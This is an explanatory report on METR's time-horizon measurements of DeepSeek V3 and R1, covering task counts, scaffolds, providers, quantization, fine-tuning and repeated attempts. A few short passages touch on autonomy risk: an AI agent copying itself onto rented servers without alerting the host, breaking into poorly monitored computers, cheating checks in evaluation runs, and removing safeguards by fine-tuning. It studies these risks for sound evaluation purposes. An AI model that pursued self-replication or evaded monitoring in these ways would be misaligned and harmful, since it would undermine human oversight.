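In its 2024 test of GPT-4o, METR instead looked for the time limit per task at which people did about as well as the agent across the tasks. For example, an agent might match people who had 30 minutes per task. This figure and a time horizon are both measured in minutes, but they can differ for the same results.

Suppose five tasks take people 15 minutes each, five take two hours each, and people always finish if they have enough time. People with a limit of 30 minutes per task would complete the five short ones. An agent that completes three short tasks and two long ones has the same total, so it matches people with 30 minutes per task. It also matches people with 15 or 100 minutes per task, because they would complete the same five short tasks.

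The time horizon takes account of which tasks the agent completed. It succeeded on 60% of the 15-minute tasks and 40% of the two-hour tasks, so the curve crosses 50% halfway between them on a logarithmic scale:

$$h = \sqrt{15 \times 120} \approx 42 \text{ minutes}$$

The gap between the two units can be large in practice. METR's own baseliners had up to eight hours per task but a time horizon of about 90 minutes, so an agent that matched them would be an eight-hour agent in the earlier unit and a 90-minute agent in the later one. Comparing an early-2025 result with METR's table of horizons therefore requires knowing which unit the result uses.

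### How few tasks carry the estimate

The harshest criticism of the metric is that it relies on too few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a post from December 2025, points out that only 14 tasks in the original suite take between one and four hours. The horizons of the leading models passed through this range during 2025, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably.

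The problem had already appeared with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded on about 60% of the tasks that take one to two hours. That seems hard to reconcile with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, since a curve with a slope of 1 predicts only about 41% success on an 85-minute task. The post's author attributes the mismatch to the tasks of two to four hours, where the model never succeeded and its failures pulled the curve down. There were only six such tasks, mostly cybersecurity contests. The author suspects that Anthropic had avoided training its model in skills that could help attackers, but offers no direct evidence.

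The post also warns that developers could raise their scores by training on tasks similar to METR's, since METR has published short descriptions of its own. It names DeepSeek as a company that could do so, without claiming that it has. METR later tested whether models had memorised tasks by leaving out those whose full instructions and solutions are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, though Claude Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. This suggests that most models hadn't simply memorised the public tasks, but it doesn't rule out training on similar ones.

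The post's author also objects that METR's method may produce exponential growth almost automatically. The author recovered a similar trend from the models' overall success rates, without looking at which tasks they had completed. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, replied that other curves give the same trend. In this explanation, growth looks exponential because task lengths are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, while the models' overall scores rise roughly steadily.

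The discussion also showed how much the link between length and difficulty depends on SWAA. Length accounts for 83% of the variation in average success rates across all tasks, but a reader who left out SWAA got only 51%. The slope of the line hardly changed. A METR author replied that a narrower range of lengths would be expected to lower the figure, since length could explain none of the differences between tasks if they all took 47 minutes. This is a fair defence of the overall relationship, but among tasks of a minute or more, which separate the models of 2025, much of the difficulty still comes from something other than length.

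METR acknowledges that its horizons for individual models are imprecise, and Kwa and colleagues write that they are more confident in the slope of the trend. They estimate that time horizons doubled every 207 days from 2019 to 2025, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days.

METR uses o1 to show why an error in one model's time horizon matters less for forecasts than an error in the doubling time. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it would take about 4.8 years to grow from o1's 39 minutes to one month of work, or 167 hours. If o1's true horizon were half as long, that date would be only 0.6 years later, whereas doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years.

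An error of a factor of two in a time horizon matters less for the forecast than for judging where V3 or R1 stood. It delays the forecast by about seven months, but it is as large as the entire gap between GPT-4o and the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR later increased the number of tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026).

The 80% horizons are even less certain. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalysed the data with a statistical model that allows for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and found that METR overstates 80% horizons by roughly a factor of ten. In METR's own checks, however, other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100%, because METR's usual curve tends to be too shallow. The slope in the worked example depends on an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so any error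 in that figure carries over to the predictions for 30 minutes and two hours.

### Messy tasks and familiar code

Messiness accounts for some of the difficulty that task length doesn't measure. Kwa and colleagues estimate that each messy feature lowers the success rate by about 8.1 percentage points. If that relationship held for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 30-minute tasks, its predicted success rate would drop from 66% on a task of average messiness to about 27% on one with eight messy features.

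That calculation is rough, since messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained. The researchers also picked features they expected to give agents trouble, which may exaggerate the effect. But agents improved about as fast on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks under an hour rose by 40 percentage points in both groups.

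In one experiment, o1 did better on a messier version of a task. The task was to find a fact in a folder of papers. METR gave the files and folders meaningless names and removed the name of the relevant report from the instructions. The time people needed, which is METR's measure of task length, rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions mentioned an "AR report", but the document was called the "ARA report". o1 often searched for exactly the words in the instructions, found nothing and guessed. Without the name, it searched more broadly.

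A horizon also depends on whose time METR measures. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix faults in METR's own software. If that ratio also applied to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon of 59 minutes, which is based on contractors' times, the horizon would be 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's time. The ratio comes from only four faults in one repository, and the contractor's repair of one of them needed changes before it could be used. The agents' results on these faults were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or a freelancer.

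## What METR found about V3 and R1 in early 2025

The results below come from METR's published data and other people's accounts, not from METR's own two reports on V3 and R1. In these sources, V3 performs level with the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on general autonomy tasks. R1 falls between o1-preview and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well behind o1. Neither METR's paper nor its tracker gives a separate result for either DeepSeek model on AI research engineering.

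### Time horizons

*AI Doubling Rate*, a web page that reproduces METR's data, lists 50% time horizons for both DeepSeek models and the five models most useful for comparison. All values are from Time Horizon 1.0, METR's original series.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 9.2 |
| **DeepSeek-V3** | December 2024 | 18.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June) | June 2024 | 18.7 |
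| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22.0 |
| **DeepSeek-R1** | January 2025 | 26.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | October 2024 | 29.6 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 41.1 |

The page is only a copy, but a dozen of its other figures, none of them for a DeepSeek model, match METR's own published values after rounding. The horizons for o1 and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet are slightly higher in this table than in METR's 2025 paper, which gives 39.2 minutes for o1, so the DeepSeek figures should be compared only with others in the table.

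These values may also differ from METR's first estimates. METR's tracker lists R1 as added on 6 March 2025 but V3 only on 27 June, so the V3 figure may come from a later test than the one METR ran early in the year. The full suite for the series has 170 tasks, but these sources don't include the number METR used in its first test of each DeepSeek model.

*AI Doubling Rate* gives no confidence intervals either. METR's intervals usually extend about a factor of two in each direction, which would put V3 between 9 and 37 minutes and R1 between 13 and 54. R1's range would then include the estimates for every other model in the table except GPT-4o.

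The ranking is still informative because much of the error is common to all the models. R1's horizon is nearly three times as long as GPT-4o's, which probably reflects a real difference. V3's is twice as long as GPT-4o's, which is weaker evidence of one. o1's horizon is about 1.5 times as long as R1's. The October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is only 10% ahead of R1, and the June version is 1% ahead of V3. These gaps are too small to rank either pair.

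The absolute horizons depend on whom METR timed. METR (2026) notes that different conventions for human times could change a horizon by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, top engineers at AI companies would finish the tasks faster than METR's contractors did, which would shorten every model's horizon. That would affect R1's 27-minute figure more than its place in the table.

Differences in scaffolds are a bigger problem for the ranking. METR ran o1 with a scaffold called Triframe, which does considerably more at each step than the basic scaffold it used for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the basic scaffold, the model suggests one command and the scaffold runs it. With Triframe, according to Kwa and colleagues, the model first writes a plan, then suggests three commands that follow the plan and three that ignore it. It rates each of the six twice, and the scaffold runs the command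 with the highest average. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, a page that collects METR's values, describes the scaffold for o1 and o1-preview as slightly modified, which understates the difference for o1. Some of o1's lead over R1 could therefore come from Triframe, unless R1 had similar help. METR's paper and tracker don't give the scaffold for either DeepSeek model.

The results only partly agree with early opinion of R1. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* described an early consensus that R1 was mostly less capable than o1, but that on many tasks its reasoning put it well ahead of everything except o1 and o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model. METR's data support the view that R1 was mostly less capable than o1. But on METR's tasks, R1 was no better than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no comparable reasoning training.

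The table also gives a rough idea of how far DeepSeek was behind American developers. R1 came out three months after the first American model with at least as long a horizon, and V3 came out six months after the first to match its own. Using its own capabilities index, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range: four to 14 months). METR's data are too imprecise to show that R1's gap was smaller than that average. If R1's horizon had been 30 minutes, the first American model to match it would have been o1, released about six and a half weeks earlier. If it had been 18.5 minutes, like V3's, the gap would have been seven months.

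### AI research engineering

Separate RE-Bench results for V3 and R1 are missing. METR's paper includes results for individual groups of tasks, but none for DeepSeek, because Kwa and colleagues ran all their models through OpenAI's or Anthropic's services. Only seven of the 170 tasks behind the time horizons in the table come from RE-Bench, so the horizons are little evidence of how well either model does research engineering.

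A model's place on general autonomy tasks is a poor substitute, because the two suites rank other models differently. Kwa and colleagues gave success rates on both HCAST and RE-Bench for GPT-4o, the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The suites agree on the better model in six of the ten possible pairs, but four of those six involve GPT-4o, which came last on both suites. Among the other four models, the suites agree on only two of six pairs. For example, o1 beat the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on HCAST but lost to it on RE-Bench. Some of these reversals could be due to chance, because there were so few successes on RE-Bench.

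The time horizons can at least suggest how many successes to expect. If the curve has a slope of 1, as it roughly does for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent with horizon *h* completes a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). For an eight-hour task, this gives

$$p_{\text{R1}} = \frac{26.9}{26.9+480} \approx 5\%, \qquad p_{\text{V3}} = \frac{18.5}{18.5+480} \approx 4\%$$

The same formula predicts 8% for o1, close to its measured 7%, and 6% for the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, well below its measured 11%. With eight runs on each of the seven tasks, R1 would succeed about three times and V3 about twice. The number of successes would therefore hardly distinguish the two models, even if the results were available. The raw scores would be more useful because they also reflect partial progress.

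### What reasoning training added to V3

R1's time horizon is 45% longer than V3's. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 scored twice as high as V3 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, but a percentage score and a length of time are hard to compare directly.

One way to put them on the same scale is to use odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model that succeeds 80% of the time has odds of 4, because it succeeds four times for every failure. With a slope of 1, the odds on one of METR's tasks are simply the horizon divided by the length of the task:

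$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{h}{t}$$

When two models attempt the same task, its length cancels out of the ratio of their odds. R1's odds of success are therefore 26.9/18.5, or about 1.45, times V3's for a task of any length. On a 30-minute task, the predicted success rate is 38% for V3 and 47% for R1. The table compares this difference with DeepSeek's scores for the two models.

| Test | V3 | R1 | Increase in the odds of success |
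|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 6.1 times |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2% | 97.3% | 3.9 times |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1% | 71.5% | 1.7 times |
| METR's tasks (50% time horizon) | 18.5 min | 26.9 min | about 1.45 times |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 1.3 times |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 1.2 times |

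The gain on METR's tasks is close to the gains on practical software work and far below those in mathematics. A flatter curve would make little difference to this comparison. With a slope of 0.8, at the lower end of what METR found for other models, the gain would be about 1.35 times.

R1's training may explain its small gain. DeepSeek hardly used software tasks in R1's reinforcement learning, and it rewarded answers to self-contained problems. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the fast growth of time horizons since 2024 may come partly from rewarding models for completing tasks that take many actions, and R1 had little of that training. But the gain could also be small because the scaffold suited R1 badly.

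The comparison may also understate what reasoning training can add, because V3 had already learned from an internal model of the R1 series. *AI Doubling Rate* puts an updated V3 from March 2025 at 23.3 minutes, more than half of the way from the original V3 to R1.

The 45% difference is uncertain. In 2026 METR reran several models on the same tasks after moving to new evaluation software. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes, a change as large as the difference between V3 and R1, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's barely changed. METR concluded that GPT-4o was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold and prompts. If one DeepSeek model was equally sensitive and the other was not, the gap between them could be much larger or smaller than 45%.

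### From relative capability to risk

On these figures, neither DeepSeek model could complete longer tasks than the best models already on the market. Someone might conclude that releasing them created no new danger from autonomous AI.

There is a reasonable case for this, since anyone who wanted a capable agent in January 2025 could already pay to use o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. METR's tasks are also relevant to the dangers in question. OpenAI, describing METR's 2024 test of GPT-4o, says the tasks were meant to be prerequisites for threats such as an AI system spreading copies of itself or accelerating machine-learning research. A model that often fails at the prerequisites is unlikely to be able to carry out the threats themselves.

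The absolute numbers support the same conclusion without assuming that existing models were safe. Kwa and colleagues look ahead to a time horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, because they cannot rule out that a system at that level could cause catastrophic harm. R1's horizon was about 370 times shorter, so it would have to double between eight and nine times to reach one month. Real attempts to cause harm would probably also be harder than METR's tasks. A single mistake does serious damage in very few of the tasks, and none of them involve other autonomous agents. An AI agent trying to copy itself onto rented servers could lose everything if one error alerted the hosting company.

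A time horizon is an average, though, and a model can be dangerous because of one unusual strength. METR expects horizons for different kinds of economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks mainly cover software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so the results don't show whether R1 could help someone make a biological weapon. Even within those fields, R1 could be ahead of o1 on a particular skill despite being behind it overall.

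The 50% level also does not reflect occasional successes on long tasks. If R1 has a 5% chance of completing an eight-hour task, 20 independent attempts would give it about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts would not be fully independent, though, since models tend to fail the same tasks every time. Repeated attempts also help only when failures have little consequence and someone can recognise a success. Breaking into a poorly monitored computer might meet those conditions, but running a business to pay for servers probably would not.

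Finding no clear improvement over existing models does not rule one out. If R1's interval is as wide as METR's usually are, R1's true horizon could be longer than the estimate for o1. A direct test would compare the two models on the same tasks and calculate an interval for the difference between them. *AI Doubling Rate* and METR's tracker contain no such comparison for R1.

The choice of existing models to compare against matters even more. o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had longer horizons than R1, but their developers could still withdraw them, which was impossible for R1. The closest comparisons are other open-weight models, and R1's horizon was far longer than those of the earlier ones in METR's series. The best of these, Qwen 2.5 72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024, had a horizon of 5.2 minutes in the *AI Doubling Rate* data. V3's horizon was more than three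 times as long, and R1's about five times. METR's series omits some important open models, such as Meta's Llama 3.3, but Second Thoughts judged that V3 had overtaken Llama 3.3 as the leading open model.

R1 therefore added little for someone who could use closed models freely. It added more for someone whom OpenAI or Anthropic would have blocked, or who wanted to remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. R1's public weights also removed one obstacle to self-replication.

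Relative comparisons can also miss gradual growth. METR found no significant increase in autonomy from GPT-4 to GPT-4o in 2024. In the later data, the horizon grew almost fivefold in 13 months, from 8.5 minutes for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 to 41.1 minutes for o1. No step from one OpenAI or Anthropic model to the next was much larger than a factor of two, which is about METR's usual error in one direction. An evaluator who asked only whether each model was clearly more capable than the last could have answered "no" nearly every time.

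## Access, elicitation and what they limit

A time horizon measures a model together with the servers it runs on, the scaffold around it and the limits on each attempt. If any of these is inadequate, the agent can fail tasks the model could have completed. Most such problems make the horizon too short, so METR's figures for V3 and R1 are better evidence of what the models can do than of what they can't do.

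### METR's procedure

For an open-weight model, METR looks for a provider, a company that runs the model on its own servers and sells access to it. The provider must run the model stably and correctly and support zero data retention, keeping no copy of what METR sends. METR then works on elicitation with a small development set of tasks, choosing a scaffold and trying to remove "spurious" failures, which seem to come from the set-up more than from a lack of ability.

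The agent then attempts a larger, separate set of test tasks six times each, with a limit on tokens and time per run. These runs, about 1,000 in total, could finish in a day, but METR often has to restart them because of faults in its software or in the tasks. Afterwards METR checks whether the model had enough tokens. It also uses language models, keyword searches and human readers to look for cheating, and several reviewers decide whether to change the scores. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

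Two of these steps keep METR from overestimating the time horizon. If METR adjusted its scaffold on the test tasks, the fixes might work only on those tasks. If it didn't check for cheating, it would count some failures as successes. The other steps mostly keep it from underestimating the horizon.

METR published this description in 2026, about a year after it first tested the DeepSeek models, and its practice had changed by then. In 2025, for example, it ran each agent about eight times per task. But parts of the procedure were already in place in 2025. According to Kwa and colleagues, METR developed its scaffolds on tasks outside HCAST and used no task-specific prompts. With the basic scaffold, a run ended when the agent submitted an answer or reached a usage limit.

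That account covers models from OpenAI and Anthropic. For V3 and R1, METR's paper and tracker don't give the provider, the scaffold, the token limit or the time METR spent on elicitation. METR added R1's first estimate to the tracker 45 days after the model's release, so elicitation for that estimate took at most 45 days. In that time METR also had to find a provider, run the tasks and check the results.

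### Access through a provider

Few organisations own a machine that can run V3 or R1. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, lists eight Nvidia H200 chips for hosting V3 and estimates that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the model itself. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 671 gigabytes in the 8-bit format DeepSeek used for training, so running it takes about 800 gigabytes. A 16-bit format would need twice as much. METR could rent such a machine and keep its tasks private, but it would then have to make sure that the model ran correctly.

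Using a provider means sending it the tasks, because the agent's instructions and whatever it reads while working pass through the provider's servers. *Think Fast* reports that METR has published only 11 of the 78 task families in HCAST. If a provider kept the private tasks and they reached a developer's training data, later models could do better on them for that reason, and their measured time horizons would be too long. R1's own result would not change. Replacing the tasks would also be expensive, since METR's human times for HCAST come from 563 attempts by 140 people. DeepSeek's own service would be an awkward choice without a guarantee of zero data retention, because the tasks would go straight to a model developer.

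The requirement leaves METR with fewer providers, and their services differ. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that speed, context length, compatibility and error handling varied materially. It concludes that a measurement applies to a particular combination of provider, model, task and time. With a shorter context, the scaffold has to remove more of the agent's record of earlier steps. With a slow provider, the agent may run out of time, and an unfamiliar error message can stop the scaffold altogether. All of these would shorten the measured horizon.

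A provider may also quantize the model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the parameters less precise. *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025) compared DeepSeek's own service with quantized copies of the March 2025 version of V3. The scores are percentages, and the last row gives the relative drop in the weighted average across the paper's tests.

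| Test | DeepSeek's service (8-bit) | About 4 bits | About 3 bits | About 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 57.9 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 31.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 85.3 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60.5 | 59.1 | 60.0 | 46.8 |
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 89.0 | 88.6 | 88.1 | 82.9 |
| Drop in weighted average | – | 1.4% | 1.9% | 14.7% |

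Moderate compression had little effect on performance in these tests. Even the drop of nearly five points on AIME could be chance, because scores on that test varied by several points between runs. Compression to about 2 bits, however, clearly reduced performance. R1 also seems to tolerate a change of format and hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that an 8-bit integer version of R1 on Huawei chips had largely comparable performance to DeepSeek's service, though the developers were assessing their own system.

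These tests mostly require a single answer, whereas an agent may need fifty good steps in a row. If each step had a 1% chance of ruining the attempt, the agent would complete all fifty about 61% of the time, but with a 2% chance that would fall to 36%. Real agents can recover from many mistakes, so the effect would usually be smaller, but a loss of quality that hardly shows in a question-and-answer test could still shorten an agent's time horizon.

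A provider can also raise the estimate by serving a newer version under the old name. The March version of V3 scored 57.9% on AIME in the table above, compared with 39.2% for the original in DeepSeek's tests. METR's published data list the two versions separately, which makes a mix-up less likely.

### What o1-preview and o1 needed

METR tested most models in its 2025 paper with a basic scaffold called modular-public. Kwa and colleagues write that OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1, seemed to struggle at first with using tools, responding to feedback and acting as agents in general. METR therefore gave o1-preview a scaffold called Duet and o1 a more elaborate one called Triframe.

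A METR researcher who discussed the o1 results online said that a few days of human effort brought substantial improvements with o1-preview. The sources don't give the size of the improvement in minutes, but they show that METR could initially underestimate a reasoning model.

In the same discussion, a commentator argued that if 70% of o1's failures were spurious, removing even some of them would be a big leap. The METR researcher replied that METR uses "spurious" broadly and includes many problems that small changes to the scaffold would not easily solve. The researcher estimated that a little effort could fix about half of the spurious failures in earlier models.

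Spurious failures can be hard to tell from real ones. In one run, a GPT-3 model had to put the name of a tool in angle brackets before and after each command. The scaffold reminded it of the format, but the model typed the name followed by a single ">", so the scaffold ran nothing. A less strict scaffold might have accepted the command, but following a written format is also a skill, and the model failed to do it even with a reminder.

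A small number of spurious failures could account for R1's whole distance from o1. On METR's usual curve with a slope of 1, R1's horizon of 26.9 minutes predicts 47 successes in 100 runs on 30-minute tasks. Suppose that ten of the 53 failures come from badly formatted commands, and that all ten runs would succeed with a better scaffold. The success rate is then 57%, and if the odds improve equally at other lengths, the horizon becomes

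$$h = 30 \times \frac{0.57}{0.43} \approx 40 \text{ minutes}$$

o1's horizon in the same data is 41.1 minutes. If only five of the ten runs succeeded, R1's horizon would be about 33 minutes. The ten failures are an assumption, since METR's paper and tracker don't break down R1's failed runs.

The time horizons of V3 and R1 may be especially sensitive to changes of scaffold. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They found that tasks taking people about 2 to 30 minutes differ little in average difficulty for AI models. A slight improvement in an agent can therefore move its horizon through much of this range. The horizons of V3 and R1 both fall within it, so a modest change of scaffold could alter either one substantially without making much difference to what the model can do.

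### What this implies for R1

R1 had the same kinds of weakness that led METR to change its scaffolds for OpenAI's reasoning models. DeepSeek reported that it was poor at structured output and could not use tools. If METR ran R1 with the basic scaffold and little adjustment, it probably underestimated R1's time horizon, and part of the measured gap between R1 and o1 came from weaker elicitation.

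On the other hand, METR had already learned from o1-preview, before DeepSeek released R1, that reasoning models could need a different scaffold, and it could have applied that lesson to R1. R1 also came within 10% of the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked well with the basic scaffold. That would be surprising if most of R1's runs had failed for trivial reasons.

Which comparisons are fair depends on the scaffold R1 used. If R1 ran with the basic scaffold, the comparison with Claude 3.5 Sonnet is fair, but o1 had extra help. If R1 ran with something like Triframe while V3 had the basic scaffold, the comparison with o1 is fairer, but some of R1's 45% lead over V3 may come from the scaffold rather than from reasoning training. METR also changed both the model and the scaffold between o1-preview and o1, so the scaffold may account for some of the increase in horizon from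 22.0 to 41.1 minutes.

More time on elicitation would probably have raised R1's time horizon, though by an unknown amount. The METR researcher had seen no groundbreaking gains from better scaffolds, but noted that other developers had substantially improved o1-preview's coding after its release with scaffolds such as AIDE. Those developers had more people and more time than METR, as do R1's users, who can keep trying new scaffolds for as long as copies of the weights exist.

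This makes the result hard to use as evidence of safety. One successful prompt is enough to show that a model can do a task, but no tester can try every prompt to show that it can't. A good safety argument needs an upper limit on what the model can do, and ordinary elicitation gives only a lower limit.

### Token and time limits

Token limits disadvantage reasoning models, which write much more before each action. With a total limit of 400,000 tokens, for example, a chat model that uses 400 tokens per step can take 1,000 steps, but a reasoning model that uses 8,000 can take only 50. A scaffold such as Triframe uses tokens even faster, because the model must write a plan, six possible commands and two ratings of each before one command runs.

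Some agents also waste part of their allowance. One of METR's cybersecurity tasks requires the agent to open a file with an unknown text encoding. Kwa and colleagues report that even the best models tried one encoding after another in a Python script, and none used the standard command that identifies a file's type. If an agent's allowance is small, this may leave too little for the main problem.

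A tight token limit mostly lowers success on long tasks, which shortens the 50% horizon. It may not have mattered much for R1, whose horizon was under half an hour, because tasks of that length usually need fewer steps than those of several hours. Half of the o1 failures that METR examined came from giving up too early, often without checking the answer, and extra tokens don't help an agent that stops before reaching its limit. If R1 behaved the same way, a scaffold that made it check its work would have helped more than a higher token limit.

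The effect of a time limit also depends on the provider. METR doesn't report exactly how long agents take on its tasks, because the time varies greatly with the provider and the set-up. A reasoning model on a slow server could therefore run out of time on a task it would finish on a faster one.

### Fine-tuning after release

METR describes choosing and adjusting scaffolds, but not training the model. People with access to the weights can train it themselves. DeepSeek needed only a few thousand examples of readable reasoning to start improving R1-Zero's confused output. With a similar number of examples, a user with the right hardware could plausibly teach R1 a scaffold's command format, which would remove one source of spurious failures. Someone with more resources could use reinforcement learning to train R1 on whole software tasks, which DeepSeek largely did not do.

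R1 gives a rough idea of how much further training can add. DeepSeek built it from the same base model as V3, and R1's time horizon was 45% longer than V3's. Because that training focused on mathematics and short programming problems, training for agentic tasks might add more. METR tested the original V3 and R1, so its results don't include any such gain and understate what a determined user could eventually get from the weights.

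Evaluators can allow for this by giving themselves an advantage over ordinary users. The METR researcher suggested testing a version that has not been trained to refuse requests, or fine-tuning the model slightly before the test. OpenAI did something similar when it gave experts special versions of its models for early biology tests. An outside group needs the developer's help to do this with a closed model. METR needed no permission to do it with V3 and R1, but it would have had to find the computing power and choose what to train for.

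Many people use weaker versions of R1. Alongside the full model, DeepSeek released "distilled" models, which are smaller and trained on R1's output. *Beyond Release* notes that the small distilled models need only a single graphics chip, and one with 8 billion parameters can run on a personal computer. METR's figure for the full R1 does not apply to the distilled models and probably overstates what they can do.

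### Running a model twice

A user can also make up for a weaker model by running it more often. In 2026 a forum user applied this idea to METR's original dataset and argued that Chinese models could match the best American ones if they simply ran twice. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

$$r = 1-(1-p)^n$$

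The user took *p* from METR's fitted curves and calculated how many attempts a Chinese model would need to match an American model's success rate. The user compared a May 2025 update of R1 with OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compared Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Claude Opus 4.5. In most cases two attempts were enough, and the user calculated that they cost less than one attempt by the American model.

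The same reasoning would put the original R1 ahead of o1. On a task of 41.1 minutes, o1 succeeds half the time by definition, while R1's predicted success rate is about 40%. Two independent attempts would raise that to

$$1-(1-0.396)^2 \approx 63\%$$

Price would hardly be an obstacle to running DeepSeek's models. *Beyond Release* lists $0.27 per million input tokens for V3 on DeepSeek's service and $3 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If both models read the same amount per attempt, V3 could make eleven attempts for the input cost of one by Claude.

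Another forum user objected that the argument relied on fitted curves instead of repeated runs, and that the attempts would not be independent. A 40% success rate on tasks of a certain length can mean that the model has a 40% chance on each task, or that it always completes 40% of them and never completes the rest. In the second case, a second attempt gains nothing. The critic added that if attempts were independent, retrying would make the American models far more capable too.

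METR's data support the objection. Nguyen and Fithian looked at sets of repeated runs by the same model on the same task. If runs were independent and their chances of success depended only on the model and the length of the task, about 60% of these sets would have had the same result every time, but 83% did.

The forum user then looked at the results task by task and accepted that the method was flawed. Among tasks that take people more than an hour, Kimi K2 Thinking almost always failed the longer ones, while the American models sometimes succeeded. More attempts would do little to close that gap. The user still expected more attempts to help on tasks that both models could sometimes complete.

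The size of the remaining benefit depends on the correlation between runs. If two attempts on the same task have a correlation of ρ, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$r = 1-(1-p)^2-\rho\,p(1-p)$$

METR's results for GPT-5 suggest a ρ of about 0.67, assuming the model always completed a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed another third and had an even chance on each of the rest. If that value held for R1, two attempts would raise its success rate on 41-minute tasks from 40% to 48%, instead of 63%. That would be slightly below o1's success rate with one attempt. With two attempts, o1 would reach 58%.

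Even the smaller gain requires a check that shows which attempt worked, such as METR's scoring programs or a programmer's own tests.

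## Later measurements, June 2025 to 2026

METR kept measuring new models after its first tests of V3 and R1, but few were Chinese. On its original scale, the gap between Chinese and American models seems to have widened during 2025. METR replaced that scale in January 2026 with one that includes no Chinese models, so its data no longer allow a direct comparison between R1 and the best models. The longest time horizon of any American model grew from 41 minutes to at least 16 hours.

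### Chinese models on the original scale

METR's index of its publications, *Evaluation reports*, dates the report on V3 to 12 February 2025 and the one on R1 to 5 March. A third report, on DeepSeek models and Alibaba's Qwen models, followed on 27 June. METR wrote all three without the companies' involvement, but it partnered with the developer for every OpenAI and Anthropic report in the index.

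On the same day in June, METR added V3 and the Qwen models to its tracker. This did not change R1's value, because METR fits a separate curve for each model.

The next Chinese entry in the tracker is Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model that Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025. According to a forum commenter, METR estimated its time horizon at 58 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%. That is about twice R1's horizon and roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. METR added the model 13 days after its release, which left little time to find a good provider and adjust the scaffold, so the estimate may be low.

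R1 came out three months after the first American model with at least as long a time horizon. Kimi K2 Thinking came out almost seven months after the first American model to meet that standard, OpenAI's o3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was two minutes shorter than Kimi K2 Thinking's, and if that counts as a match, the gap is more than eight months.

To depend less on which model happens to cross the line, one can estimate how far a model was behind the American trend:

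$$L = d + T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{h_{\text{best}}}{h}\right)$$

Here *h* is the model's horizon, *h*<sub>best</sub> is the longest American horizon when it was released, *d* is the number of days since the leading American model came out, and *T* is the doubling time. On the original scale, METR found a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

| Chinese model | Horizon (minutes) | Leading American model | Its horizon (minutes) | Its age (days) | Estimated lag |
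|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.9 | o1 | 41.1 | 46 | 113 days |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 58 | GPT-5 | 138 | 91 | 227 days |

By this estimate, the lag grew from just under four months to seven and a half. But a twofold error in either ratio would change the corresponding lag by 109 days, nearly the whole difference between the two models' lags. The data therefore suggest that the gap widened but do not establish it.

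Between then and 8 May 2026, METR added eight more models to the tracker, all from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its log for that period has no entry for DeepSeek V3.2 or for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which came out in April 2026. METR warns against reading the tracker as a complete record of the most capable models, because METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize tests that help assess the risks of autonomy.

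### The larger task suite of January 2026

Time Horizon 1.1 changed the tasks and the software that runs them. METR added 73 tasks, all from HCAST, and removed 15, which brought the total from 170 to 228. The new suite has 157 HCAST tasks, the same 66 SWAA tasks and five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. METR replaced Vivaria, its own evaluation software, with Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute develops.

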